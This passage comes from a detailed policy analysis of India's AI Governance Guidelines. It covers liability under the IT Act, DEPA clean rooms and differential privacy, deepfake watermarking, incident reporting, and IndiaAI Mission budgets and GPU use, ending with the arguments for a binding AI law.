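The IT Act assigns liability according to what a company does, and none of its roles was designed for a company whose system generates the content. The ministry describes the Act as technology neutral, which means that it applies to computers that run AI, but this does not settle which role such a company has. In December 2023 and March 2024, the ministry issued advisories warning intermediaries that they could lose their immunity if they did not act against deepfakes, but that warning gives little incentive to a developer that never had immunity.

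The drafting committee wants Parliament to amend the IT Act to clarify how developers, deployers and users fit into categories such as "intermediary" and "publisher". It doesn't propose any wording or say whether AI developers should have their own safe harbour. A safe harbour as broad as section 79 might leave the woman with only the man to pursue, but if developers were liable for every misuse, a company could be punished for an image it had made serious efforts to prevent.

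The committee's compromise is graded liability, under which a company that blocked sexual images of real people would presumably bear less responsibility than one that advertised its ability to create them. Until Parliament amends the Act, however, courts would have to determine each company's liability from the current text.

### Radiology software and the sex of a foetus

The committee's most specific example of a gap is in the Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act, which forbids determining the sex of a foetus and telling the parents, to prevent the selective abortion of girls. The authorities enforce it largely by registering clinics and controlling who can buy ultrasound machines. The committee warns that people could determine a foetus's sex by misusing AI models that analyse radiology images, and asks for a review of the Act with this in mind.

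The ban on revealing the sex probably covers someone who uses AI to do it, because it applies to any person and any method of communication. The controls are weaker, because a registered clinic might make a scan for a lawful medical reason and a relative could later run the image through a model on an ordinary laptop. An inspector visiting the clinic would find nothing wrong. An amendment could extend the controls to software, for example by requiring radiology tools to withhold any result about sex.

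This example shows why the committee prefers amendments. A general AI law would probably not mention sex selection, and the officials who enforce the present Act already know how people try to evade it. But relying on amendments requires someone to notice each possible misuse of AI and check the relevant statute. The committee noticed this one and left the rest to the wider legal review. It cites finance as one sector where such work had already begun.

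### How ministers defended the position

At the launch in November 2025, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the ministry's focus was on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau. The government also pointed to existing law in Parliament on 3 December, when an MP asked whether it had set up independent bodies to audit how AI systems use personal data. MeitY's *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the reply by Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, that the DPDP Act requires certain large data handlers to appoint an independent auditor. He did not name any public body that audits AI. The auditors required by the Act check compliance with data protection law, so a recruitment tool could pass the audit and still discriminate.

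Prasada gave a fuller defence in the upper house on 19 December, in an answer published as the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Prasada made the claim in the title, and also said that the guidelines create no new statutory mechanisms "such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies". Any legal limit on high-risk AI must therefore come from existing statutes and sectoral rules. SEBI's regulations, for example, set such a limit for stockbrokers. A company in a sector without such rules can deploy a high-risk system without anyone's approval, as long as it does not break another law.

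In 2026, the ministry still maintained that existing laws were enough to protect users, according to the journalist Amit Singh (2026) in *Communications and Information Technology Committee calls for comprehensive AI law*. These included the new data protection rules and a three-hour deadline for removing deepfakes. The parliamentary committee was not satisfied and asked the government to examine whether a comprehensive law was feasible.

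The ministry had also exaggerated what one of the existing laws does. It told that committee that section 66D of the IT Act penalises offensive messages, including fake news. The section on offensive messages was 66A, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2015 for violating free speech. Section 66D covers cheating by impersonation, so it would not apply to a false political video that neither impersonates nor cheats anyone.

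The Home Ministry was more open to new legislation. It told the parliamentary committee that the existing framework was "gradually evolving", and that the government was drafting the long-planned Digital India Act to deal with emerging AI issues. This could be compatible with the guidelines, because the act would replace the IT Act and could settle how the law classifies AI companies without becoming a separate AI law. But replacing the main digital statute is a much bigger step than the targeted amendments in the guidelines.

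The legal review became a task for the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), an inter-ministerial body reported as newly formed in April 2026. Its mandate includes identifying regulatory gaps and assessing whether laws need to be amended, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026).

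## The case for voluntary measures and compliance built into technology

Until the legal review is finished and Parliament has amended the statutes, India's AI Governance Guidelines call on companies to fill much of the gap by adopting safeguards voluntarily and using systems designed to make breaking the law difficult. Neither measure creates a new legal duty.

### Voluntary codes and the rewards for joining

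MeitY describes voluntary measures as optional, flexible and free of legal penalties, and an annexure sorts them into four types. A company can adopt general principles, such as NASSCOM's playbook for developers. It can also follow technical standards, sign a collective pledge such as the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, or undergo an audit that leads to a certification mark. How much a company should do depends on the risk. For a low-risk app, a transparency report and a complaints channel may be enough.

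The committee supports voluntary codes partly because a company or industry body can revise them faster than Parliament can amend a statute. Voluntary codes also let regulators watch dozens of companies test for bias in their own ways and learn more about what a binding rule should require. The committee acknowledges that this only works if companies report their results in a form that regulators and ordinary users can understand.

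To attract companies, the committee suggests offering access to regulatory sandboxes, public recognition through certificates or ratings, technical help, and venture capital for firms that innovate responsibly. Technical help is the easiest to supply. Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, describes a handbook that guides Indian developers through data protection and responsible design at each stage of a project. NASSCOM was among the handbook's reviewers.

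The value of a sandbox depends on the sector. Its main attraction is legal immunity during a test, which could matter a lot to a lender supervised by the Reserve Bank. A company selling recruitment software needs no approval, so it would gain little and would still have to publish what it tested and what risks it found. Most venture capital is private, and the committee does not explain who would direct it to responsible firms.

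### Pressure instead of penalties

Nobody can fine a company for breaking a voluntary code, so the committee lists other ways to hold companies to their commitments. Companies would publish the results of red-teaming and impact assessments. They would certify their own compliance, with auditors or standards bodies checking the certifications, and write their commitments into their terms of service. Competitors and civil society groups would watch for violations, and regulators and parliamentary committees could call companies in for questioning.

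The terms of service may matter most, because a customer can sue over a broken contract and a false promise about a product may also violate consumer law. Peer monitoring is weaker because outsiders need information to spot a violation, and the guidelines let companies send sensitive transparency reports to regulators in confidence. The value of certification depends on the standard used. The guidelines list 26 AI standards from the Bureau of Indian Standards, but many of them cover terminology, risk management or other internal processes. A company could follow those and still sell a product that treats some groups worse than others.

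One objection to voluntary measures is that careless companies, which cause much of the harm, can opt out. The committee answers that existing laws still bind these companies and that voluntary measures are only one layer of protection. It argues that, above all, firms need to "feel meaningful pressure to comply". It describes voluntary compliance as a first step, after which "binding legal enforcement may be necessary", and expects sectoral regulators to make some measures compulsory as the industry matures.

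The committee set no test for when that should happen. The closest it came was a compliance schedule that MeitY may publish, and the wording does not make clear whether the nine to twelve months end with the schedule's publication or with compliance. It is unclear whether MeitY ever published a schedule. Press reports of its AI announcements in late October 2026, days before the twelve months ended, do not mention one. The government did make labelling synthetic content compulsory in February 2026, as Clifford Chance's *Artificial Intelligence in 2026* notes, but it did so through the IT Rules.

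There is little evidence of how many companies have adopted voluntary measures. In June 2026, NASSCOM and the UN human rights office held a consultation in New Delhi on putting AI principles into practice. According to Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), participants discussed the gap between global principles and conditions in markets like India, where organisations often have limited resources and infrastructure. The organisers gave no figures on adoption. In the Reserve Bank's 2025 survey, only about a third of the institutions with AI checked for bias. This is a rough baseline for finance, but the survey predates the guidelines and covers an industry with a strong supervisor.

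### Writing a rule into a machine

The techno-legal approach is meant to depend less on goodwill. Its software can block a forbidden operation, much as a limiter in a lorry's engine prevents speeding without relying on the police to catch the driver. It can also log the operation for an auditor.

The committee expects automated checks to cost less than paperwork and to work at the scale of Aadhaar and UPI. It recommends these checks where regulators have a clear objective and many people would benefit, and notes that they tend to work best when somebody has already tested them.

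In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser developed the idea in a white paper (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). The white paper is more critical of existing law than the guidelines are. According to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*, it describes enforcement as coming largely after the harm, under statutes not designed for the risks of AI's full lifecycle. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* reports that it therefore proposes controls at five stages of an AI system's life, starting with data collection.

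Building compliance into technology works much better for some rules than for others. A computer can enforce "use these records only for this training run", but someone must choose a measure of discrimination before it can enforce "do not discriminate against anyone".

### DEPA, from consent token to training run

The committee's main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which began in finance. Suppose a lender wants to see a loan applicant's bank statements. The applicant uses an "account aggregator", a go-between for financial data, to approve a consent token, a digital record of what she is sharing and with whom. Her bank releases the statements only if the token is valid, so the software enforces the permission requirement in data protection law.

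Training an AI model takes the records of thousands or millions of people, and asking each of them for consent would be slow. DEPA for AI Training therefore replaces the individual's consent token with a contract between institutions. It handles bulk data after the institutions have removed names and other identifiers, according to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026).

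Imagine that three hospitals want to let a startup train a model to find brain tumours on MRI scans, which is one of the demonstrations in iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training*. The parts of the system would fit together roughly like this:

1. The hospitals strip the identifiers from their scans and offer the data through an exchange platform.
2. The hospitals and the startup sign an electronic contract that software can read. It sets the purpose, the privacy safeguards and any payment.
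3. The startup sends its training program to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically which software it is running. The hospitals can then release the scans only to a clean room that runs the agreed program.
4. The program trains the model inside the clean room and adds random noise, to limit what the model can reveal about any one patient.
5. The startup leaves with the model but never receives the scans. Records of where the data came from and how the program used it remain available for checking.

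Sood summed this up at the launch of MeitY's handbook on the system: "the model travels to the data, rather than the data travelling to the model" (quoted in webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026)).

The clean room relies on special hardware called a trusted execution environment. It lets people use a cloud company's computers without trusting the company's software, including the operating system, as *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) explains. They still have to trust the chip's maker.

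The noise is there because removing names does not make patients anonymous. A rare tumour, an age and a district may be enough to identify someone. The technique is called differential privacy, and in its simplest form it has an exact definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's records. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for every set of possible results S,

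P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε sets how strong the protection is. If ε is 0.1, including one patient can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times as likely, so differential privacy guarantees very little unless ε is small. The program limits how far any single record can change the model at each step, then adds noise to the change, with more noise for a smaller ε.

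Noise also makes the model less accurate, which is the first drawback the committee concedes. Accuracy can fall most for small groups, because noise easily hides a pattern that appears in only a few records. A hospital network that adds noise to protect patients' privacy could therefore end up with a model that misses tumours in an under-represented community.

The committee also concedes that DEPA has little influence once training is over. The clean room could not stop an insurer from later using the startup's model to refuse cover to people with early signs of disease. The contract might forbid such uses, but the hospitals would have to discover the breach and go to court, as with any other contract. So the committee wants audits for bias, transparency frameworks and sectoral rules for sensitive uses as well.

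The committee does not discuss some difficulties. Developers who never see the raw data will find it harder to notice mislabelled scans. Patients also have no part in the process, since only the hospitals sign. The handbook rejects simple anonymisation because of the risk of re-identification. If a scan can still identify a patient, it may remain personal data under the DPDP Act, and a contract between institutions may not replace the patient's consent.

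Mondaq's *Data Clean Rooms* similarly says that clean rooms in general can become a "compliance loophole" unless the parties establish a lawful basis and keep checking for re-identification. The handbook also presents DEPA Training as digital public infrastructure for AI. Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026), in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*, object that no Indian statute defines such infrastructure or sets safeguards for it. The software can enforce whatever the parties agree to, so the protection it provides depends on the terms of their contract.

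MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, unveiled the handbook in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026. The ministry prepared it with iSPIRT. Sharad Sharma, an iSPIRT co-founder who sat on the drafting committee, compared the launch to the announcement of UPI in 2016. The handbook describes India's problem as a "data deadlock", in which hospitals, banks and agencies hold useful data but have good reasons not to share it. It estimates the potential gain at $500 billion of AI-driven value by 2030, and warns that without such a framework large companies will pull further ahead of startups.

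So far these are projections. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) describes a draft framework, with pilots in finance and healthcare still being planned. The software is also unfinished. *DEPA for Training*, iSPIRT's guide to its code, calls the clean-room implementation a work in progress that "should not be used in production", and iSPIRT's account of the demonstrations lists fine-tuning of large language models as a future feature. The design credibly addresses one problem, access to sensitive data, but organisations can decline to use it, just as they can decline to sign a voluntary code.

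### Watermarks and provenance records

The committee also looked to technology for help with deepfakes. A watermark is a pattern that an AI tool hides in an image, recording or text, where software can detect it but people can't notice it. Provenance metadata is a record attached to a file. Under the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program records how the file was made and edited, then signs the record cryptographically so that software can later check whether anyone has tampered with it.

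Metadata and watermarks both work well for people who want to be honest. Screenshots and some social media uploads remove the metadata. Watermarks survive more handling, but cropping, heavy compression or a pass through another AI model can weaken or erase them. Someone running a freely downloadable model can often switch the watermark off. A file with no metadata or watermark may therefore still be AI-generated.

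The presence of a mark can also mislead people. A forger might copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it, or use a camera that signs its files to photograph a fake image on a screen. The signature would be valid, because it shows only that the camera recorded the file.

MeitY's committee accepts that malicious actors can bypass these tools and that tracing content can threaten privacy. A record that leads investigators to the maker of a deepfake could also lead them to a whistleblower who filmed an official taking a bribe. The committee wants international experts to develop common standards, "with a focus on certifying information as genuine", and test them rigorously. Certifying genuine content is a more realistic aim than catching every fake, since newspapers and election authorities have good reason to keep their signatures intact. Certification would not help the woman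 in the sexual deepfake case much, because such a video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### A national record of AI incidents

The proposed national incident database could have a "federated" design, by which the committee means that sectoral regulators or other authorised bodies would keep local databases and the national system would query them. A health regulator, for example, could keep its own records while central officials searched for every case in which an AI tool missed a diagnosis.

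Searching across the incident databases only works if they all describe incidents in the same way, so the committee asks for a standard format. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has already drafted one for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure. Both individuals and organisations could report incidents, and part of the system would hold classified information about cyberattacks and disinformation.

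What counts as an incident is less clear, because the guidelines define it in two ways. The main text quotes the OECD's definition, which includes any harm from the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system. The glossary's definition covers systems that malfunction, behave unpredictably or produce unintended results, even if the harm is only potential. A deepfake made with a tool that worked as intended would count under the OECD's definition but probably not under the glossary's. If a model gave a wrong dose and a nurse caught it in time, that would count only under the glossary's.

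Companies would report incidents in confidence and "without the threat of penalties". This is reasonable, because a hospital that expects a fine has an incentive to keep quiet. But the committee does not say whether a regulator could investigate an incident it learned of through the database, or whether an injured patient could see the report. With complete protection, a company could use a report to escape the consequences of serious negligence, but few companies would volunteer reports with no protection at all. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a paper by Ravindran and Geetha Raju that the committee cites, also asks who should be responsible for acknowledging and managing incidents, which the guidelines leave to later design.

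The government had not yet set up the database in January 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *India unveils "techno-legal" AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk* (2026). It is unclear whether the database has opened since. Without it, the planned risk classification lacks its main source of evidence, and regulators have less evidence for deciding which voluntary measures should become compulsory.

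### Who pays when a diagnosis goes wrong

Graded liability gives companies another reason to adopt voluntary measures. Liability depends on a company's function, the risk involved and the care it took, so a company that had followed a recognised standard could offer that as evidence of care and might be held less liable. The committee does not list this among its incentives, though it may persuade companies more than a certificate would.

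Suppose an AI tool reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. One firm trains the model on images from large city hospitals and discloses this in its documentation. Another firm adapts the model for the portable machines used in district hospitals and adds a warning for images too blurred to trust. A district hospital with too few radiologists ignores the warnings and sends home everyone the tool clears. One of these patients has tuberculosis and goes untreated for months.

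The hospital would probably bear most of the responsibility, because it made the decision about the patient and ignored a clear warning in a high-risk setting. The firm that adapted the tool would bear less, provided it had tested the warning properly. The original developer might bear very little, because it was open about the limits of its data. But if the warning appeared on half of all scans, staff would soon learn to ignore it, and the adapting firm would look careless. If the developer had hidden poor results from portable machines, it would bear much of the responsibility.

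The committee does not weight the three factors or say how the patient would collect. Suppose a court values the harm at 1,000,000 rupees and assigns 70% to the hospital, 20% to the adapting firm and 10% to the developer, but the adapting firm is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the patient gets 800,000 rupees. If the patient can recover the full sum from the hospital, the hospital has to pursue the others. Graded liability is compatible with either rule, but the choice determines who bears the risk that a small AI company cannot pay.

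The FREE-AI report's tolerance for first-time errors, which MeitY's committee left to each regulator, raises the further problem of deciding what counts as a first error. The committee accepts that AI systems can cause harm despite reasonable precautions. A regulator might therefore be lenient with a hospital after one missed diagnosis, but habitually ignoring warnings is hardly a one-off error. If 200 hospitals use the same tool, it could make the same mistake 200 times, with each counted as a hospital's first error. A regulator would need something like the incident database to notice the repetition.

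Liability is harder still to divide when an AI agent acts with little supervision, using several companies' software. On 30 October 2026 the Data Security Council of India, an industry body for data protection, published a guide to this problem. The guide explains how existing legal doctrines apply to AI agents and proposes no new standards, according to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026). Responsibility may fall on the organisation that uses the agent, the integrator, the product company, the toolmaker, the cloud provider or the model developer. The Council calls it "legally flawed" and "commercially paralysing" to choose between holding the user or a supplier responsible, a view that fits well with graded liability.

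The guide emphasizes that hosting affects liability. A company that runs an agent on its own infrastructure and controls its decisions would probably become the main party responsible for what the agent does, while outside hosting can spread liability among suppliers. The hospital in the example might prefer to run the X-ray tool on its own servers to keep patients' scans in the building, but it would then be less likely to share liability. Companies can also take on liability without knowing it, for example when employees use AI features in a browser that management hasn't reviewed. The guide does not bind courts. It is a discussion paper that the Council plans to update with comments from industry, according to Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026).

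## The case for building capacity first, and what the IndiaAI Mission has funded

Codes and liability rules apply once people in India are building or using AI. The first two pillars of the guidelines, infrastructure and capacity building, are for people and firms that cannot yet build or use it. Those who put capacity first think India's larger risk is missing the benefits of AI or depending on foreign companies for them.

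MeitY says the "primary goal at this stage" is to use AI for growth, inclusive development, resilience and competitiveness. The drafting committee expects wide adoption to raise productivity and create jobs, and it sees services in Indian languages as a way to reach people whom digital technology has left out. Telecoms, media, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing are adopting AI quickly, while agriculture, education, healthcare and public services are behind because they lack infrastructure. For small businesses, the committee suggests tax rebates on certified AI products, special loans, cheaper computing power and ready-made software for trades such as textiles and food processing.

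S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, raises the worry about dependence in his foreword, where he writes that computing power, data and models are limited to "a few global players". In August 2026 he called the aim "strategic autonomy", a term he preferred to "sovereign". Rediff's *Why India Needs Strategic Autonomy In AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that he wants India to have enough of its own capability in key parts of AI and to avoid relying on any single source, while staying in trusted global supply chains. For example, a crop advice service built on one foreign company's model would suffer if that company raised its prices or left the market.

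Domestic models would reduce that risk, but India would still train them on imported chips. Most of the work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which come mainly from one country (News On AIR, *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*, 2026). Krishnan's version of autonomy allows some dependence like this, as long as other countries also need something from India.

### Why infrastructure counts as governance

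The committee defines governance to include education, infrastructure and diplomacy as well as regulation. This could be a way of relabelling industrial policy, but the committee also argues that nobody can test an AI system for safety or fairness without data and computing power.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a rural health helpline's speech recognition misunderstands speakers of a minority language more often than Hindi speakers. With 100 recordings from each group, the tester finds errors in 10% of the Hindi calls and 16% of the others. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in five even if the system were equally accurate for both groups. With 1,000 recordings from each group, the same gap would almost certainly be real. Collecting and transcribing those recordings is the hard part for many Indian languages, so the committee wants standard "evaluation datasets"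 that represent India's population. It also wants affordable computing power so that developers can check whether their safeguards still work with very large numbers of users.

Training matters for similar reasons. The committee observes that officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge the AI products they are buying or to manage the risks. It also wants police and prosecutors to learn how to investigate crimes involving AI.

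This is a good argument for funding tests and training. It is a weaker argument for funding capacity in general, because a startup can use cheap GPUs to build a product without ever testing it, and each new product gives regulators more to watch. The argument also doesn't justify delaying rules. The committee's own action plan puts legal review and wider access to computing power in the same short-term stage.

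### What the government approved and what it spent

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) over five years. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to Parliament, shows how the money is divided.

| Pillar | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
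| Innovation centre (domestic models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Actual spending has been far lower. The yearly figures come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), a review of the ministry's budget by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. India's financial year begins in April.

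| Year | Ministry asked for | Budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | | |

*All amounts in crore rupees.*

By the end of 2025, more than a third of the way through the Mission's five years, the ministry had spent about 276 crore, or 2.7% of the outlay. The unit that runs the Mission had received 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to the website veda.ng's summary of an annex to a parliamentary answer. Even if the ministry spent its full revised budget for 2025-26 and its full budget for 2026-27, it would have used only about 1,820 crore after three budgets. To spend the rest on time, it would need nearly 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the current budget. The skills pillar is funded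 for eight years, which slightly reduces the amount needed in those two years.

MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the first phase went into setting up institutions, consulting and writing operating rules, and that work had recently accelerated. The figures partly support this, since spending in nine months of 2025-26 was 13 times that of the whole previous year. *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) instead describes a restrained budget, with the government favouring practical uses over large investments in frontier models. That may describe the finance ministry's priorities, but a slow start explains the numbers better than a deliberate choice. MeitY asked for twice what it got for 2026-27, and the finance ministry had cut MeitY's 2025-26 budget because several programmes, including the Mission, spent little in the first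 half of the year.

Public money for AI also comes from outside the Mission. *India AI Mission* (2026), a budget analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that a new research and innovation fund, with 200 billion rupees budgeted for 2026-27, covers AI among many other fields. In July 2026 the Cabinet approved Semicon 2.0, a chip programme with an outlay of 1.27 trillion rupees, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about 12 times the Mission's outlay, but the programme supports the semiconductor industry and does not replace the Mission, whose five years run to March 2029.

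### Two rupees in every thousand for safety

Krishnan writes in the foreword that the success of all the Mission's pillars "rests upon" Safe and Trusted AI. Yet the Mission allocated only about 0.2% of its outlay to that pillar, a fifth of what it set aside for overheads.

By December 2024 the ministry had chosen eight projects for the pillar. One team is working on "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. Others are developing ways to reduce bias in healthcare systems, tools to measure fairness, and an open-source kit for auditing algorithms. An agency report in Lokmat Times later put the number of responsible AI projects at 13. If they shared the pillar's entire allocation equally, each would get less than 1.6 crore. The Mission's safety targets also include setting up AISI.

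The 0.2% share probably understates the support for safety. A team writing a fairness test needs researchers and good data more than thousands of GPUs, and it could apply for computing time under the largest pillar. The figure is also a share of the planned outlay, because the ministry has not reported a matching breakdown of what it spent. Still, the committee's best argument for counting infrastructure as governance was that tests need resources. The Mission could support that argument by reserving some GPU time and dataset funding for tests, or by requiring tests from the developers it subsidises.

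### GPUs on the list and GPUs in use

Most of the Mission's GPUs belong to private cloud companies. The Mission approves the companies, agrees prices with them and pays part of the bill for eligible users. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* puts the subsidy at 40% and the average price before the discount at 115.85 rupees per GPU hour, so a startup would pay about 70 rupees. More powerful chips cost more. The lowest monthly rate for an Nvidia H100, a chip suited to training large models, was 134.10 rupees an hour in May 2025, of which the user would pay about 80 rupees.

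By MeitY's count, 38,231 GPUs were available as of 31 August 2025, almost four times the Mission's original target of 10,000. The February 2026 explainer of the MeitY guidelines still gave a figure of just over 38,000, alongside a new target of 100,000, and so did a minister in March.

It also doesn't show how many of the chips were running. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that by June 2025, cloud companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then. The most useful figures come from a letter the Mission sent to cloud companies, which the Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Of the 33,099 GPUs companies had committed, the Mission had assigned 12,638 to users, who were running 7,418 (22% of the total). MeitY has not published these numbers. If they are right, the shortage of computing power is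 at least partly a problem of matching users with chips. Takshashila Institution had warned in 2025 that the eligibility conditions would leave much of the capacity idle.

The Mission pays its share when people use the chips, so low use also helps explain the low spending. Low use leaves the cloud companies with expensive idle equipment. In October 2026 the government floated adding 10,000 GPUs and planned to guarantee GPU use for up to five years, according to Aryan (2026), in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*. The additional chips would bring the total to about 48,000, less than half the target. The guarantee would presumably reassure companies reluctant to buy more chips, but it could also leave the government paying for hours nobody needs. The government is also looking at Indian-designed chips for inference, which means running a trained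 model.

### Who got the computing power

By March 2026 the Mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 for government bodies, 46 for startups and small firms, and 27 for researchers, according to News On AIR. By August there were 237 projects, with a combined 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). All 38,231 GPUs running day and night would supply those hours in about ten days.

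The total probably leaves out the largest users, the companies that train domestic models. One of them, Sarvam AI, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours, nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects. Takshashila Institution likewise found that more than 85% of a compute subsidy of over 1,100 crore went to domestic generative models. It describes the subsidy as "disbursed", but the amount exceeds the ministry's total spending on the Mission by then, so it is more likely the amount the ministry had approved.

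So far, the Mission has concentrated computing power more than it has spread it. Its supporters could answer that a good model in Indian languages is shared infrastructure, since hundreds of small firms could build on it without training their own. Sarvam was selected to build an open-source system, which would make this easier. The argument depends on how good the models are and whether other firms use them.

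### Models, datasets and students

According to the guidelines, four startups in the first phase would get support for up to 25% of their computing costs, 40% of it as grants and 60% as equity. A startup with a computing bill of 100 crore could receive up to 10 crore as a grant and 15 crore in exchange for shares. Sarvam's reported subsidy was instead 98.68 crore on a bill of 246.71 crore, which is the Mission's general 40% discount. It took the form of debt that converts into shares and could give the government a stake of 1% to 2%. This subsidy is nearly five times the Mission's total allocation for safety.

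By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals for domestic models, which meets the Mission's target of 15 to 20 models in development. Twelve are for large models that handle several kinds of input, and eight are for small language models. ANI also counted 62 prototypes of AI applications and 20 solutions in use. These numbers don't measure whether a model answers a farmer's question correctly in Odia, or does so better than a foreign model the farmer could already use. Takshashila Institution judged in February 2026 that the most advanced reasoning models still came from American and Chinese labs, and saw the Indian models mainly as a way for citizens to interact with public services. Independent tests would show how well the models do this. Krishnan made his remarks on autonomy when AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, launched a platform for such tests.

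AIKosh, the Mission's platform for sharing data and models, had 1,500 datasets in August 2025 and more than 9,500 according to the February 2026 explainer. But PIB, the government's press office, had reported 7,541 only four days before the explainer, so at least one of the two figures was probably out of date or counted something else. The number of models on the platform rose more slowly, from 217 to 273. The number of datasets is also weak evidence of their quality or of how many would help someone test a system for bias.

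The figures on training need even more caution. The guidelines describe various programmes as "currently supporting" more than 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, but these are also the Mission's targets for its full term. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* reports 686 fellowships awarded, about 5% of the combined target, although the guidelines may also include students in other programmes. The explainer also describes a network of 570 data labs, which matches the 27 labs that officials had set up plus 543 that they had only approved. A government would need to count plans and results separately to know whether capacity is growing.

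### One ministry for promotion and regulation

MeitY describes its work as the "development, promotion, and regulation" of the electronics and IT industry. It runs the Mission, chooses the startups that get support and sets GPU targets. It also administers the IT Act and would draft the amendments on who is liable for AI systems. Its minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, is responsible for both the GPU guarantees and the promised consultation paper on regulation.

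Because the ministry both funds AI development and shapes the rules for it, it has a reason to be lenient with the companies it supports. If a model funded by the Mission produced sexual deepfakes on request, a strict liability rule could ruin the developer and a project that ministers had presented as a national achievement. The government's possible stake in Sarvam is small, so avoiding embarrassment may be a stronger motive than protecting money. These roles also overlapped when the guidelines were written. Abhishek Singh, who then headed the Mission, sat on the drafting committee, which recommended "empowering" the Mission.

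One advantage is that officials who have watched companies train models know more about what a rule would cost and which promises are realistic. Subsidies also give them influence over developers whom no existing law requires to test anything. MeitY's control is also limited, since the Reserve Bank and SEBI write and enforce their own rules for finance.

The ministry's budget is heavily weighted towards promotion. For 2026-27, it allots 464 crore of its 21,633 crore to what it classes as regulatory authorities, and most of that goes to cybersecurity and product testing. The Data Protection Board gets 10 crore, a hundredth of the Mission's budget. Subsidies cost more than supervision, so the gap alone doesn't prove neglect, but the board had spent nothing by the end of 2025 and so cannot have done much supervising by then.

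MeitY has acted against large platforms, through the March 2024 advisory after the Gemini episode and the 2026 rules on labelling AI-generated content. Imposing a rule that raised costs for the developer of a model the Mission had funded would be a harder test. Separating funding from regulation would remove the conflict, but a new regulator would need technical staff, and many of the officials with relevant experience now work on the Mission.

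## The case for a binding AI law

Critics of the guidelines want Parliament to write a strict AI statute, which a ministry could enforce even against AI companies it funds. These critics, who don't all want the same law, include digital-rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), legal scholars, members of Parliament from both the ruling party and the opposition, and people who work on the safety of advanced AI.

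### The AI Impact Summit

The government scheduled the India AI Impact Summit for 16 to 20 February 2026 and billed it as the first global AI summit in the Global South. More than 100 countries took part in its working groups, according to the Press Information Bureau. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home* reports that the resulting declaration emphasised voluntary frameworks, open platforms, capacity building and fair access to AI. The guidelines also emphasise voluntary frameworks. Sinha had argued earlier that the guidelines achieved little beyond giving the government a framework to bring to the summit.

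The campaigners Nikhil Dey, who works for the public's right to information, and Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded IFF, objected to the summit itself. Dey and Gupta (2026) called its theme, which promised AI for humanity and inclusive growth, "an empty slogan". They argued that the law already kept information from citizens, so nobody should imagine that citizens had a say.

Safety researchers also used the summit to argue that safety has to grow as fast as capability. They spoke at a session on who was building safeguards to match the new systems, described in Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law*. AI Safety Connect, a group that brings researchers and officials together, held the session. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a government account of another session, accepts that the most advanced AI is improving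 faster than the institutions meant to govern it.

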